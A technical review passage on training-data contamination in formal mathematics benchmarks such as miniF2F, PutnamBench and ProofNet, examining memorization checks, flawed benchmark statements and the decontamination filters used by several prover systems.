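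However, a model that has probably read an informal solution often still cannot write the Lean proof. Worked solutions to the Putnam exams are also widely available, but Pythagoras-Prover proved only 93 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (14%) with the same 2,048 attempts. PutnamBench problems are harder, so the gap between 93% on miniF2F and 14% on PutnamBench does not measure how much recall helps.

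### Two early arguments against recall

Developers were aware of the contamination problem early on. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) describes a system that starts from an informal proof, uses OpenAI's Codex model to turn it into an outline in Isabelle, and fills in the gaps with an automated prover. Its developers argued that Codex could not have memorized miniF2F's formal problems or their proofs because its training text was older than the benchmark's public release.

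This argument is sound for the formal layers of the benchmark, but it does not apply to the informal layer, because the contest problems and their solutions had been public for years or decades. The gap matters especially for this system, which starts from an informal proof. If a person supplies that proof, recall of the idea doesn't matter because the test is openly one of translation, but if a language model drafts it, the score may include remembered solutions. The argument also fails for models trained after the release, including every 2026 prover in the table.

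*Lean-STaR* (2024) presents a prover that writes a short thought in ordinary language before each tactic, and checks for memorization by comparing the prover's outputs with the reference proofs. A prover that had memorized the reference proofs should reproduce them, so differences count as evidence against memorization.

A word-for-word match with a published proof across hundreds of lines would be strong evidence of recall, but miniF2F's reference proofs are often short. One problem defines a ∗ b as aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. The published proof substitutes the definition and lets Lean do the arithmetic. Almost anyone would write something similar, so a match means little. A mismatch doesn't rule out recall either, because a model could change one tactic in a memorized proof or have memorized a different published proof, for instance from Compfiles. For 172 of the 244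 test problems, Hu and colleagues found no proof in miniF2F's repository to compare with.

Such a comparison can also miss cases where seeing a proof helped a model that did not copy it. In the ProofEvolve experiment, the prover solved new problems when its prompt included relevant proofs. Less than a tenth of these new solutions were exact copies, but the examples probably helped with some of the others.

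### Tuning to the test

In November 2024, Jason Rute, a co-author of the 2021 mathlib audit, criticized the use of miniF2F on the grounds that a benchmark can lose its value without anyone copying a proof. He did so on the Lean community's chat forum, in the thread *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* (Rute and Poiroux, 2024). His main example was Harmonic, a company that had reported 90% on miniF2F. He said that it had probably used a lot of computing power on each problem, had changed the problems, and had "specifically trained on problems very similar to the test problems." He also suspected that DeepSeek was unknowingly using test problems in reinforcement learning, though he offered no evidence. He added that none of this is necessarily wrong, but that benchmark designers should plan for it.

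Training on similar problems is ordinary preparation if the score is meant to show that a system can solve school contest problems, since human contestants also practice on old contests, but it inflates the score as a measure of general theorem proving. Thomas Zhu, one of the developers of miniCTX, reported in the same discussion that some techniques greatly improved results on real Lean projects and had no effect on miniF2F. Evidently one ability can improve without the other, so miniF2F is an unreliable guide to general proving even when nothing has leaked.

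Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce some of Harmonic's changes, which made some problems easier and others harder. In Harmonic's version of the 2 ∗ 6 problem, the model only has to prove that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO became harder. It asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the original miniF2F statement leaves out the second part, which Harmonic restored. A 90% score on the altered set is therefore not comparable with a 90% score on the original, and it is unclear whether it overstates or understates performance on the original.

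Rute also pointed to a conflict of interest built into such benchmarks. People who want better results in future contests have good reason to formalize past ones, so archives of formal solutions cover more and more of the test set. He expected PutnamBench to have the same problem soon and mentioned hidden problems and newly written ones as possible remedies.

Tsoukalas (2024), one of PutnamBench's developers, had noted a few months earlier that many projects used miniF2F's validation half for more than evaluation. He proposed splitting PutnamBench by year, allowing older problems to be used for validation and possibly training and reserving newer ones for testing. The split would make clear which uses are legitimate, but the newer problems' informal solutions would still be on the web.

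### Faulty statements as a rival explanation

Rute estimated that 10–20% of the statements in benchmarks released without proofs contain mistakes that make them trivially true or false. These mistakes also affect scores, in ways that can look like contamination. A suspiciously high score may come from recall or from statements that are easier than the problems they represent. A lower score on a corrected version may mean that the model had memorized the old wording or that the new statements are harder.

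The broadest evidence is a 2026 audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues of miniF2F, ProofNet and three other Lean benchmarks. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings across 13 released versions, which contain about 10,300 problems if overlapping versions are counted separately. Most findings were warnings, for example about a possible division by zero, which Lean evaluates to zero instead of rejecting. In 398 cases the checkers proved a serious defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. Of these, 199 were ProverBench items that relied on an unproved axiom. The seven versions of miniF2F had between 0 and 13 serious defects each. The audit did not cover PutnamBench.

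Ammanamanchi and colleagues then corrected 20 provably defective problems from four datasets and tested two provers on both versions. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers scored 0 of 20. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B proved 2. On ProofNet, however, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. Impossible problems lower a score and weakened ones raise it, so faulty statements can either hide inflation or be mistaken for it.

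Ospanov and colleagues found both effects within miniF2F. The original version contains 16 unprovable statements, 13 in the test half, so no valid score on that half could exceed 231 of 244, or 94.7%. They also classed 40 test problems as simplified and 45 as excessively simplified. One example is a 1981 IMO problem that asks for f(4, 1981), while the formal version asks only for a rule that links f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y).

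The table shows how many test problems three provers solved, with 32 attempts each, before and after the corrections. The corrected edition used here is the milder of the two in miniF2F-v2, and its statements still include the answers.

| Group of test problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable before (13) | 0 → 4 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 8 |
| Simplified (40) | 29 → 23 | 36 → 29 | 37 → 33 |
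| Excessively simplified (45) | 21 → 10 | 37 → 27 | 42 → 36 |
| All other problems (146) | 72 → 63 | 106 → 105 | 121 → 104 |
| Whole test half (244) | 122 → 100 | 179 → 166 | 200 → 181 |

The row for all other problems is calculated by subtraction, assuming the first three groups do not overlap. A rise in difficulty would explain the losses on simplified problems, so they are weak evidence of recall. Goedel-Prover-V2's loss of 17 problems in the last group is harder to explain this way, since Ospanov and colleagues did not class the original versions of those problems as too easy. The model could have lost ground because it had learned the original wording or because it is sensitive to small changes in how a statement is written, and some of the loss could be chance. Only a rewrite of the problems that holds difficulty fixed could separate these explanations.

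Nobody can have published a proof of the original versions of the 13 repaired problems, because none exists. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 8 of the repaired versions (62%), compared with 74% of the whole corrected test half. The 62% is close to a score on problems without published formal proofs, although 13 problems is a very small sample and other people had already released corrected versions of some miniF2F statements.

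Results on the corrected edition hint more clearly at contamination in formal translation. On the test half, a translation model from the Kimina project fell from 88.1% on the original problems to 79.5% on the corrected ones, and the Herald model fell from 55.3% to 51.6%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. Human experts judged all the translations. If the corrected problems were just harder to translate, o4-mini's score should have dropped too. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the specialized translators may have seen the original pairs of problems and Lean statements in training.

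Defects in the checking process can inflate scores as well. Lean versions before 4.20 had a bug that let the tactic `apply?` report success on a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to it, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Pythagoras-Prover's evaluation ran on Lean 4.9, which has this bug. A few false successes would hardly change a miniF2F score above 90%, but they matter more on PutnamBench, where a prover may solve only a few dozen problems.

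PutnamBench also needed corrections to its statements before anyone could finish it. Aleph received each problem in English and Lean, and it identified 28 Lean statements that did not match the English. Staff at Logical Intelligence checked each correction by hand, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28. This is about 4% of the benchmark, below Rute's estimate, but it counts only the errors found in this run. Earlier systems ran on the uncorrected statements, so some of their failures may have been on false statements.

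## Textbook exercises and the ProofNet translation benchmark

miniF2F and PutnamBench mainly test proving. For formal translation the usual test is ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. A model that has read an exercise in training gains little, whereas one that has read the benchmark's Lean version already has the answer. A mathlib theorem with the same content is an answer too, although a translator is supposed to know mathlib's definitions, and the line between knowing the definitions and remembering a theorem built from them is hard to draw.

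### ProofNet and its versions

*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) collects 371 exercises in analysis, algebra, topology and other undergraduate subjects, each with an English statement, a Lean 3 statement and an informal proof. Annotators proficient in Lean wrote the formal statements and adapted most of the informal proofs from online solution manuals, so versions of those proofs were public before the benchmark existed. The adapting was sometimes careless. For example, one exercise concerns groups of order 312, but its informal proof treats a group of order 351.

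Azerbayev and colleagues knew that language models train on mathlib, so they left out statements that were in the library or likely to join it. mathlib favors the most general form of a theorem, so they chose exercises that apply general results to particular cases, such as groups of order 312. This did not exclude every such statement, as ReProver's one-line proof of the exercise on the nonzero elements of a finite field shows. It also could not keep the benchmark out of later training data once ProofNet was online, in February 2023.

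In the first tests, a human expert judged each translation. OpenAI's Codex got 13.4% right. With four related mathlib statements added to the prompt, it got 16.1% right, and the share of its outputs that compiled rose from 23.7% to 45.2%. In one exercise, Codex had made up the name `simple_group`, and one of the added statements contained the real name, `is_simple_group`. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* dates Codex's training data to before June 2021, so Codex cannot have seen the benchmark, which makes these scores a useful baseline.

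An independent team published a Lean 4 version in March 2024, and DeepSeek's developers made another. Both convert the Lean 3 original almost line by line, including its mistakes. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found errors in 118 of the 371 Lean 4 statements (31.8%). They went through the set three times, reading every statement, running DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to see whether its proofs exploited a flaw, and searching for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. They released the corrected set as ProofNet#, with 185 problems for validation and 186 for testing. In the forum exchange with Rute, Poiroux conceded that every additional version raises the chance that one ends up in training data.

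### Comparing outputs with the reference statements

Poiroux and colleagues also looked for signs that the models they tested had memorized ProofNet. These included GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Llemma, an open model for mathematics whose developers excluded ProofNet from its mathematical training text. The researchers gave each model 12 worked examples and then an exercise to translate.

All the models had training cutoffs before March 2024, when the Lean 4 statements appeared, so none could have trained on them. But a model might have memorized the older Lean 3 statements and converted them to Lean 4. To check for this, Poiroux and colleagues compared the models' raw outputs with the March 2024 version, which keeps the assumptions and terms in their Lean 3 order.

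They first looked for exact matches and found none. This was uninformative because every theorem in the benchmark has a name like `exercise_29_1`, and the models choose other names. They then normalized the spacing, deleted comments and theorem names from both the reference statements and the models' output, and compared what was left, which they call fuzzy matching. No model matched more than four reference statements in the validation half, or 2.2%, and two of those four came from the prompt. Across all models and experiments, nine different statements matched, including the two from the prompt.

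When GPT-4o could choose among 50 attempts per exercise, it translated about 82 validation problems correctly. Even if GPT-4o was the model with four matches, word-for-word recall of the reference could explain only two of those 82.

### What a match is worth

One of the matching statements comes from an exercise in James Munkres's topology textbook, which asks for a proof that the rational numbers are not locally compact. The reference is:

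```lean
theorem exercise_29_1 : ¬ LocallyCompactSpace ℚ
```

`¬ LocallyCompactSpace ℚ` means that the rational numbers are not locally compact. A translator who knows mathlib's name for the property has almost no choices left. They could write `LocallyCompactSpace ℚ → False` instead, but hardly anyone would. The match shows that the model knows mathlib's vocabulary, and a model that had never seen ProofNet would probably have written the same line.

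A longer exercise can be formalized in many more ways. One analysis exercise involves three metric spaces, two functions between them and a conclusion about uniform continuity. Its Lean version in the 12-example prompt names all five objects and four assumptions, and labels the assumptions `hY`, `hgc`, `hgi` and `h`. Two people working separately would be very unlikely to make all the same choices, so a match would be strong evidence of copying. Apart from the two that came from the prompt, none of the matches is that long. The most elaborate of the rest concerns an open set U and a closed set A, with assumptions labeled `hU` and `hA`. The letters are from Munkres, and the labels follow Lean custom.

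Two of the matched references are wrong, and shared mistakes are better evidence of recall than shared correct answers. One says that for every finite group there is a natural number m such that every element raised to the power m is the identity. The exercise needs m to be positive, since m = 0 satisfies the statement trivially. The other says that the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices has no ideals except the trivial ones, but mathlib's `Ideal` means a left ideal, and this ring has many nontrivial left ideals. Both mistakes are easy to make, especially the second, since `Ideal` is the obvious name to use. They make recall a little more plausible for these two exercises but don't come close to establishing it.

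The comparison would probably miss a remembered statement with one renamed variable or two swapped assumptions, since the clean-up covered only spacing, comments and theorem names. It would probably also miss a statement that the model remembered in Lean 3 and converted badly. A model could also have learned from the benchmark which mathlib definitions an exercise needs and used them to write its own statement, which would raise its score without producing a match.

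The count of matches also lacks a baseline. Llemma would be a natural one, since its developers kept ProofNet out of its mathematical training text, but Poiroux and colleagues report only the highest count among the models. Their result rules out wholesale recitation by the models of early 2024, but this may not hold for newer models, which may have trained on the Lean 4 versions. In November 2024, Rute thought it was already too late to hope that the Lean 3 pairs were not in training data. Poiroux considered the Lean 4 version safe for most closed models, but only for a few more months.

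### Answers in the prompt

The two matches from the prompt come from a leak unrelated to training. Azerbayev and colleagues wrote the 12-example prompt for their own tests, and Poiroux and colleagues reused it to keep their scores comparable. Four of the 12 examples are ProofNet problems, two in each half, so a model could copy the answers to those problems from the prompt. One of the four asks for a proof that a set is open if every point in it has an open neighborhood inside the set.

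Poiroux and colleagues kept the prompt as it was and removed the four problems from all their scores. This changes scores by at most about 1.1 percentage points. Codex's 13.4%, for example, corresponds to 25 of the 186 test problems. If both leaked test problems were among the 25, its score without them would be 23 of 184, or 12.5%. A search of the training data would not have found this leak, because it was in the prompt.

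### Searching the web and reading raw outputs

Another check for recall in translation relied on less direct evidence. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, had Codex translate competition problems into Isabelle and judged 38 of 150 translations perfect. The result surprised them because there was so little Isabelle text for Codex to learn from. The largest Isabelle library, the Archive of Formal Proofs, takes up 180 megabytes, less than 0.18% of Codex's training data, and hardly any of the Isabelle text online is paired with English statements.

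Wu and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they searched Google for the translations in their case studies. They tried each one with and without the word "Isabelle", with and without quotation marks and special characters, and in fragments such as "n mod 8 = 7". The first page of results never showed anything related. The same kind of search did find pieces of Isabelle text that they knew were online, which gives the negative result some weight. They said they were confident that the model had not memorized its translations.

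The search covered only a few case studies, however, and a search engine's index is a poor substitute for a training set. The fragment above also comes from a very short statement, that a number with remainder 7 on division by 8 has remainder 3 on division by 4, so a match would have meant as little as the one on the rational numbers. A mistake in another case study is perhaps better evidence against copying. Codex needed the concept of a linear function and wrote `linear f`, a term that Isabelle does not have and that text copied from a working Isabelle file would not contain.

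Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, examined model outputs instead of the web. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 33B, whose original training data included web pages and GitHub code, on 332,000 pairs of statements. Each pair matched a formal statement from mathlib or the Archive of Formal Proofs with an English version written by GPT-4. On 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from ProofNet, 16% of the fine-tuned model's Isabelle statements and 18% of its Lean statements needed little or no correction.

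To check for contamination, Jiang and colleagues read the model's outputs from before the extra training and found nothing resembling the reference statements. Most of the outputs were LaTeX or Python. One looked like Isabelle but was not valid, and it ended with comments that mentioned a well-known contributor to the Archive. They attributed these comments to half-memorized arXiv papers. They concluded that contamination was not a serious issue.

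That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The original model could not write Lean or Isabelle, and none of its outputs compiled, so its failure to reproduce a reference is weak evidence about what was in its training data. The scores come from models trained further in both languages, and that training could make memorized text easier to produce.

One printed example shows why their outputs needed the same scrutiny. The exercise gives a criterion for a number to be a primitive root modulo an odd prime. Two of the further-trained models wrote a conclusion that matched the reference symbol for symbol, but they got the assumptions wrong. The Isabelle library's terms may force that wording, or the models may have remembered a library lemma. One of them named its theorem `residue_primroot_iff`, a name in the style of a library lemma. Jiang and colleagues argued that overlap with the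 libraries was unlikely because formal libraries rarely accept exercises. This is true of most exercises, but the finite-field exercise is an exception.

### RLM25

Poiroux and colleagues also built a test, RLM25, from material newer than their models. It contains 619 pairs of English and Lean statements from six projects that formalize research-level mathematics. People wrote both halves of every pair, because each project has a *blueprint*, a LaTeX document that sets out the mathematics in English and links each statement to its Lean version. The six projects became public between October 20, 2023 and March 22, 2024, after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff in March 2023 and Llemma's release in August 2023. GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023, the month the first project appeared, so the gap is small for that project's 111 statements. The dates cannot rule out contamination for models trained since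 2024.

The table shows the share of statements that each model translated correctly in a single attempt, according to BEq+, the equivalence test in Lean.

| Test | What the model sees besides the English statement | Llama 3 8B | Llemma 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet#, test half | 12 examples | 3.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| RLM25 | 12 examples | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| RLM25 | The file so far, without theorems and proofs | 6.6% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
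| RLM25 | The file so far, without proofs | 20.3% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o drops from 18.5% on ProofNet#, a public benchmark, to 1.5% on RLM25, whose text is newer than the model's training data. The rest of the table suggests that the drop comes from missing context, although it looks like contamination. Research projects define their own objects and notation, and a model given only an English sentence cannot know what the project calls them in Lean. When the prompt included the part of the file before the statement, without the proofs, GPT-4o did better on RLM25 than on ProofNet#.

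The gap between models is more informative than their scores, since a hard test lowers every model's score. GPT-4o scores almost three times as high as Llemma on ProofNet#, but the two are level on RLM25 when given the file. This would be expected if GPT-4o had read ProofNet's Lean 3 statements and Llemma had not. But Poiroux and colleagues suspect that the earlier theorems in a file also serve as worked examples, and the third row supports this. Without those theorems, the two smaller models lose far more than GPT-4o, which leads again, though by less than on ProofNet#. So the tie is partly due to patterns that a weaker model can imitate, and ProofNet has no such patterns. The rest of the gap on ProofNet# could come from recall, or just from GPT-4o being better at textbook mathematics.

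All the scores in the table are probably too low. On a large sample of translations, BEq+ recognized only 48.3% of those that people had judged correct, and human graders gave GPT-4o 31.0% on ProofNet#, not 18.5%. Human verdicts are also uncertain. *SemantEq* (2026) reports a review of ProofNet test translations that people had labeled equivalent in data published by Poiroux and colleagues. The review changed 102 of those labels to not equivalent. The reviewers compared each translation with the Lean reference instead of the English exercise, so some of the changes may reflect the different standard.

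RLM25 also helps with a case of second-hand contamination. Lean Workbook, the large public set of competition-style problems, comes from a translation model that its developers had trained on miniF2F and ProofNet. Anyone who trains on Lean Workbook may therefore pick up benchmark material indirectly. Poiroux and colleagues compared Llemma 7B with a version trained further on this set:

| Test | Llemma 7B | Llemma 7B trained further on Lean Workbook |
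|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 16.0% | 28.5% |
| ProofNet#, test half | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| RLM25, with the file | 24.2% | 23.6% |

The gain on miniF2F more likely comes from practice on similar problems than from leakage. Lean Workbook consists of the kind of problem that miniF2F contains, so the model had practiced on similar material without necessarily seeing the test. Poiroux and colleagues warn that some leakage may have happened, and the gain on miniF2F fits that, but ProofNet could have leaked by the same route, and the extra training brought no gain there.

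### Material outside mathlib

In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also tested translation on text whose definitions are not in mathlib. They used Con-NF, a Lean project about the consistency of an unusual set theory. A language model wrote the English statements, which makes them less natural than a blueprint's. With eight attempts, the previous best method scored 12.83% on ProofNet and 4.58% on Con-NF. Their own method, which first searches for the definitions that a statement depends on, scored 18.18% on ProofNet and 16.86% on Con-NF.

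The search closed most of the gap between the two tests, which suggests that the older method failed on Con-NF mainly because it lacked the project's definitions. If recall of ProofNet had been the main reason for the gap, supplying definitions should not have closed most of it. As with RLM25, a low score on unfamiliar material suggests memorization only if missing definitions don't explain it. The survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes two similar tests for Isabelle, one made of definitions from Wikipedia and the other of definitions from arXiv papers.

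Difficulty must also be ruled out. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent translation model on six newer benchmarks, but not on ProofNet. Three of the six cover algebra at increasing levels, from elementary abstract algebra to the foundations of algebraic geometry. With eight attempts per statement and a language model as judge, the model scored 97%, 63% and 37% on these three. The score thus fell by 60 points as difficulty rose within a single field, a far larger change than any effect of recall that the checks on ProofNet could have revealed.

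Pu and colleagues had also removed every training example that shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with a test item. Such a filter can also miss short exercises. The exercise on the rational numbers has fewer than 13 words in English and only a few symbols in Lean, so a training file could contain both and still pass the filter.

### Reworded exercises

Rewording the English text is another way to check for memorization. If a model has memorized which Lean statement goes with a particular sentence, rewording that sentence without changing its meaning should lower the model's score. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested this on ProofNet in Lean and miniF2F in Isabelle. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reworded the problems, then each translated the originals and both sets of rewordings.

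Scores were often higher on reworded exercises. Claude's first attempts compiled for 37.5% of the original ProofNet exercises, 45.3% of those reworded by GPT-4o-mini and 47.2% of those reworded by Claude. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 9.7% on the originals to 7.3% and 7.0% on the two reworded sets. Moore and Shah also used BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences an output shares with the reference. For first attempts, it rose in seven of eight comparisons. They concluded that translation models are sensitive to wording.

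These results neither support nor rule out recall. The models produced the new wording by translating the formal statement into English, not by rephrasing the original English sentence, so the new version could spell out types and conditions that a textbook leaves unsaid, in an order that follows the reference. That makes the translation easier and would raise the overlap with the reference even for a model that had never seen the benchmark.

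The scores also do not measure correctness. A statement can compile and still be wrong, and Azerbayev and colleagues had already found that BLEU was a poor measure of correctness. When they added mathlib statements to Codex's prompt, its accuracy rose by 2.7 points while its BLEU score fell by more than 10. To detect recall, a rewording test would have to start from the English exercise, hide the formal statement from the rewriter, and have people grade the translations.

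## Removing benchmark problems from a training corpus

The checks on ProofNet were based on model outputs. Developers can also search the training data for test problems and delete any they find, which is called decontamination. The result depends on what they count as a match and how much of the training data they can search.

### The filter in daVinci-Prover

*daVinci-Prover*, published in November 2026, describes its filter step by step. Its developers started from Qwen3.5, a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained the models further on 33.7 billion tokens of mathematics and Lean. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote most of this text, working from public problem collections. Before training, the developers filtered the Lean examples as follows:

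1. Delete the comments and the proof. This leaves the theorem's *signature*, which consists of its name, variables, hypotheses (assumptions) and conclusion.
2. Normalize the characters, so that two encodings of the same symbol count as one.
3. Split the signature into tokens (here names, numbers and symbols).
4. Replace the theorem's name with a placeholder.
5. Compare the result with the signatures in every available version of each benchmark. Only an exact match counts.
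6. Confirm the match automatically only if the signature has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters.
7. Delete the whole *parent example* that contains the match.

A match also counts as confirmed if the original statements are byte-for-byte identical or if a record traces the training example to the benchmark. For prose problems, the complete statements must match exactly after similar clean-up and contain at least 12 content tokens (roughly, words and symbols other than fillers like "the"). A person must review cases where only the theorem's name matches or the texts are merely similar.

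A parent example is the full record of one attempt at a problem. The developers cut long parent examples into pieces of up to 32,000 tokens and repeated some of them in the corpus. A later piece may contain the end of a proof without the theorem, so a filter that deleted only the pieces matching a benchmark problem would leave part of the proof behind.

| Benchmark | Problems | Found in the training data | Share |
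|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 244 | 16 | 6.6% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 360 | 9 | 2.5% |
| ProofNet (test half) | 186 | 2 | 1.1% |
| ProverBench | 325 | 1 | 0.3% |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 1 | 0.1% |
| FATE (abstract and commutative algebra) | 350 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 2,137 | 29 | 1.4% |

The 29 problems accounted for at most 11.55 million tokens, or about 400,000 per problem. Together they made up at most 0.034% of the corpus. The average training sample had about 3,500 tokens, so each problem may have appeared in roughly 100 samples, although sample lengths vary widely. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores jumped at around 100 copies. A problem can therefore take up a tiny share of a corpus and still appear often enough for a model to memorize it.

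The count for miniF2F looks low. Most of its problems come from well-known contests, and the corpus drew partly on Art of Problem Solving, a forum where contestants discuss such problems. The filter may have missed copies because it requires exact matches.

### The filter applied to a small theorem

The following theorem is invented. It gives three equations and asks for the sum of the unknowns.

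```lean
theorem sum_of_three (x y z : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 2 * x + y + z = 10)
    (h₁ : x + 2 * y + z = 11)
    (h₂ : x + y + 2 * z = 15) :
    x + y + z = 9 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` combines linear equations. Here, adding the three hypotheses gives four times the sum, which is 36. Without the proof, the signature has 56 tokens and about 115 characters including spaces, so it passes both thresholds. Suppose this theorem is a test problem and the training data contains one of these copies:

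| Copy in the training data | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another theorem name and another proof | Found | The filter ignores both |
| `h₀` and `h₁` in reverse order | Missed | The tokens come in a different order |
| Variables called a, b and c | Missed | The filter hides only the theorem's name |
| Conclusion written as 9 = x + y + z | Missed | The tokens come in a different order |
| The problem reworded in English | Missed | Prose must match the benchmark's own wording |

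`linarith` proves all the Lean copies in the table, so a model that learned the proof from any of them would have the answer to the test problem. A reviewer might still notice some of the missed copies, but the 29 overlaps include only confirmed matches.

### Thresholds and false positives

The thresholds in step 6 also exclude some exact matches. One miniF2F problem is to prove that if a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, twice the number leaves remainder 1. Its Lean signature has 24 tokens but only about 50 characters. If the training data contained this theorem under another name, the filter would not confirm the match on its own. The ProofNet statement that the rational numbers are not locally compact has only six tokens.

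The developers introduced the thresholds to avoid false positives from short or generic statements, which can match without any copying. For removal, however, the reason for a match hardly matters, because a training example with an identical signature almost always contains the test problem, and usually a proof of it. A threshold makes more sense when the aim is to report how much of a benchmark has leaked. Lowering the thresholds would probably remove little training data, since removing all 29 problems took out only 0.034%.

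In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) filtered a collection of Isabelle proofs by removing every theorem that shared a name with one of 3,600 test theorems. This deleted more than 10,000 theorems, so most of the deletions were probably false positives. The researchers considered such strict filtering acceptable to limit contamination, and about 251,000 theorems remained.

False positives are a bigger problem when a filter looks for shared passages instead of whole statements. The usual method for prose looks for any run of 13 words that a training document shares with a test item. Such a run may be an exam instruction that appears in thousands of documents. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training corpus for general language models, uses the usual remedies of converting the text to lower case, dropping common words such as "the", and removing standard instructions.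 It also ignores any run that appears in the benchmark's own training half.

Searching for longer n-grams produces fewer false positives but misses more copies. Azerbayev and colleagues searched their corpus for 30-grams from the MATH test set, which consists of competition problems in ordinary prose. They found matches for about 7% of the problems and 0.6% of the solutions. Searching for 20-grams gave similar results but with false positives. They read 100 of the matching web pages and found that 41 had no solution, 49 had a different solution with the right answer, nine had a solution with a missing or wrong answer, and one had the benchmark's own solution.

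"Llemma: An Open Language Model for Mathematics" did not remove MATH problems that shared a 30-gram with its training corpus, and instead compared scores on problems with and without such a match. On the hardest level, the larger Llemma model solved 6.08% of the problems with a match and 6.39% of those without. The other levels showed no clear pattern. A single match therefore did not mean that the model had memorized the answer. However, a 30-gram search cannot find paraphrases, so some of the problems without a match may also have been in the corpus.

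### Filters in other systems

Pu and colleagues' 13-word filter left about 367,000 training pairs. It would find the copy of the invented theorem with reordered hypotheses, because the last hypothesis and the conclusion still form a long identical run of words, but it would miss the copy with renamed variables.

*Pythagoras-Prover* compares statements after standardizing the variable names, which would find the renamed copy. It also looks for shared runs of 10 words in prose and 5 tokens in Lean, and compares texts using embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). It then checks for statements with the same structure and proofs that follow the same template. Many unrelated theorems open with the same 5 tokens, such as `(x y : ℝ`, so the 5-token check is only useful together with the others.

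*AuXSpec* (2026), a system that translates descriptions of programs into formal specifications, matches problems by identity instead of by text. It removed 21 training samples that came from its own 300 test problems. For Verina, a benchmark of verified programming tasks, it followed the links in the problem descriptions to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and removed 166 samples of the linked problems. A recount found no samples of either kind left. This method works however much the wording differs, but it needs a record of where each problem came from, and only 43 of Verina's 189 problems linked to LeetCode.

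| System | What counts as a match | Reordered hypotheses | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Prover* | The whole signature | Missed | Missed |
| Pu and colleagues | Any run of 13 words or symbols | Found | Missed |
| *Pythagoras-Prover* | Several comparisons of text and structure | Probably found | Found |
| *AuXSpec* | The same source problem | Found if the source is known | Found if the source is known |

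These systems used different training data, so a low count of overlaps in one of them may mean cleaner data or a weaker filter.

### The base model and the teacher

Even a perfect filter removes benchmark problems only from data that developers can search. daVinci-Prover's developers filtered both the 33.7-billion-token corpus and the roughly 36,000 worked examples for the final training stage. They started from Qwen3.5, so they could not filter the much larger body of text that Alibaba had used to pretrain it. Filtering the later data does not remove a proof that the base model has already memorized.

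With eight attempts per problem, the smaller model proved 92.6% of the test half of miniF2F after the final training stage alone. Adding the 33.7-billion-token corpus raised this to 93.9%. The filter removed the overlaps it could find from the corpus, so they did not contribute to the 1.3-point gain. But most of the score may come from what the base model could already do or had memorized, and these results do not distinguish between the two.

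A *teacher model*, which writes training examples for another model, is a second possible source of contamination. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote proof plans, auxiliary lemmas and full proof attempts for this corpus, and it proved 95.9% of miniF2F under the same test conditions. If it has memorized a test proof, the filter blocks that proof under the exact test statement, but the proof could still reach the model being trained under a slightly different one, such as a lemma or a variant of the problem. The training proofs that Pythagoras-Prover took from Goedel-Prover-V2 carry the same risk.

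Jason Rute and Auguste Poiroux discussed the gap in the base model in November 2024, in the forum thread mentioned earlier. Poiroux suggested Llemma and its training corpus as a safe basis for research on formal translation, because its developers had excluded ProofNet. They also left out the miniF2F repository when they collected Lean code from GitHub. Rute replied that these exclusions covered only Llemma's additional training. Llemma builds on Code Llama, which builds on Llama 2, both from Meta, and Rute said it wasn't known whether Meta had trained either model on ProofNet.

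Poiroux agreed that nobody outside Meta could be sure. He pointed out that both base models had a training cutoff of September 2022, before ProofNet's release in 2023, but conceded that Meta might have accidentally included it in later fine-tuning data. He thought the main problem was the lack of transparency about training data. Azerbayev and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained Llemma. Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's pretraining data, so the Llemma team used a different public corpus as a stand-in.

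The argument from dates is fairly strong for ProofNet's formal statements. It does not cover the textbook solutions behind them, which were online earlier, or miniF2F, which came out in 2021. Before Llemma's filtered training, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama already proved 20.5% of miniF2F's test problems in Lean, and the Llemma model of the same size proved 26.2%. The filter on miniF2F therefore applied only to the training that added the last 5.7 percentage points.

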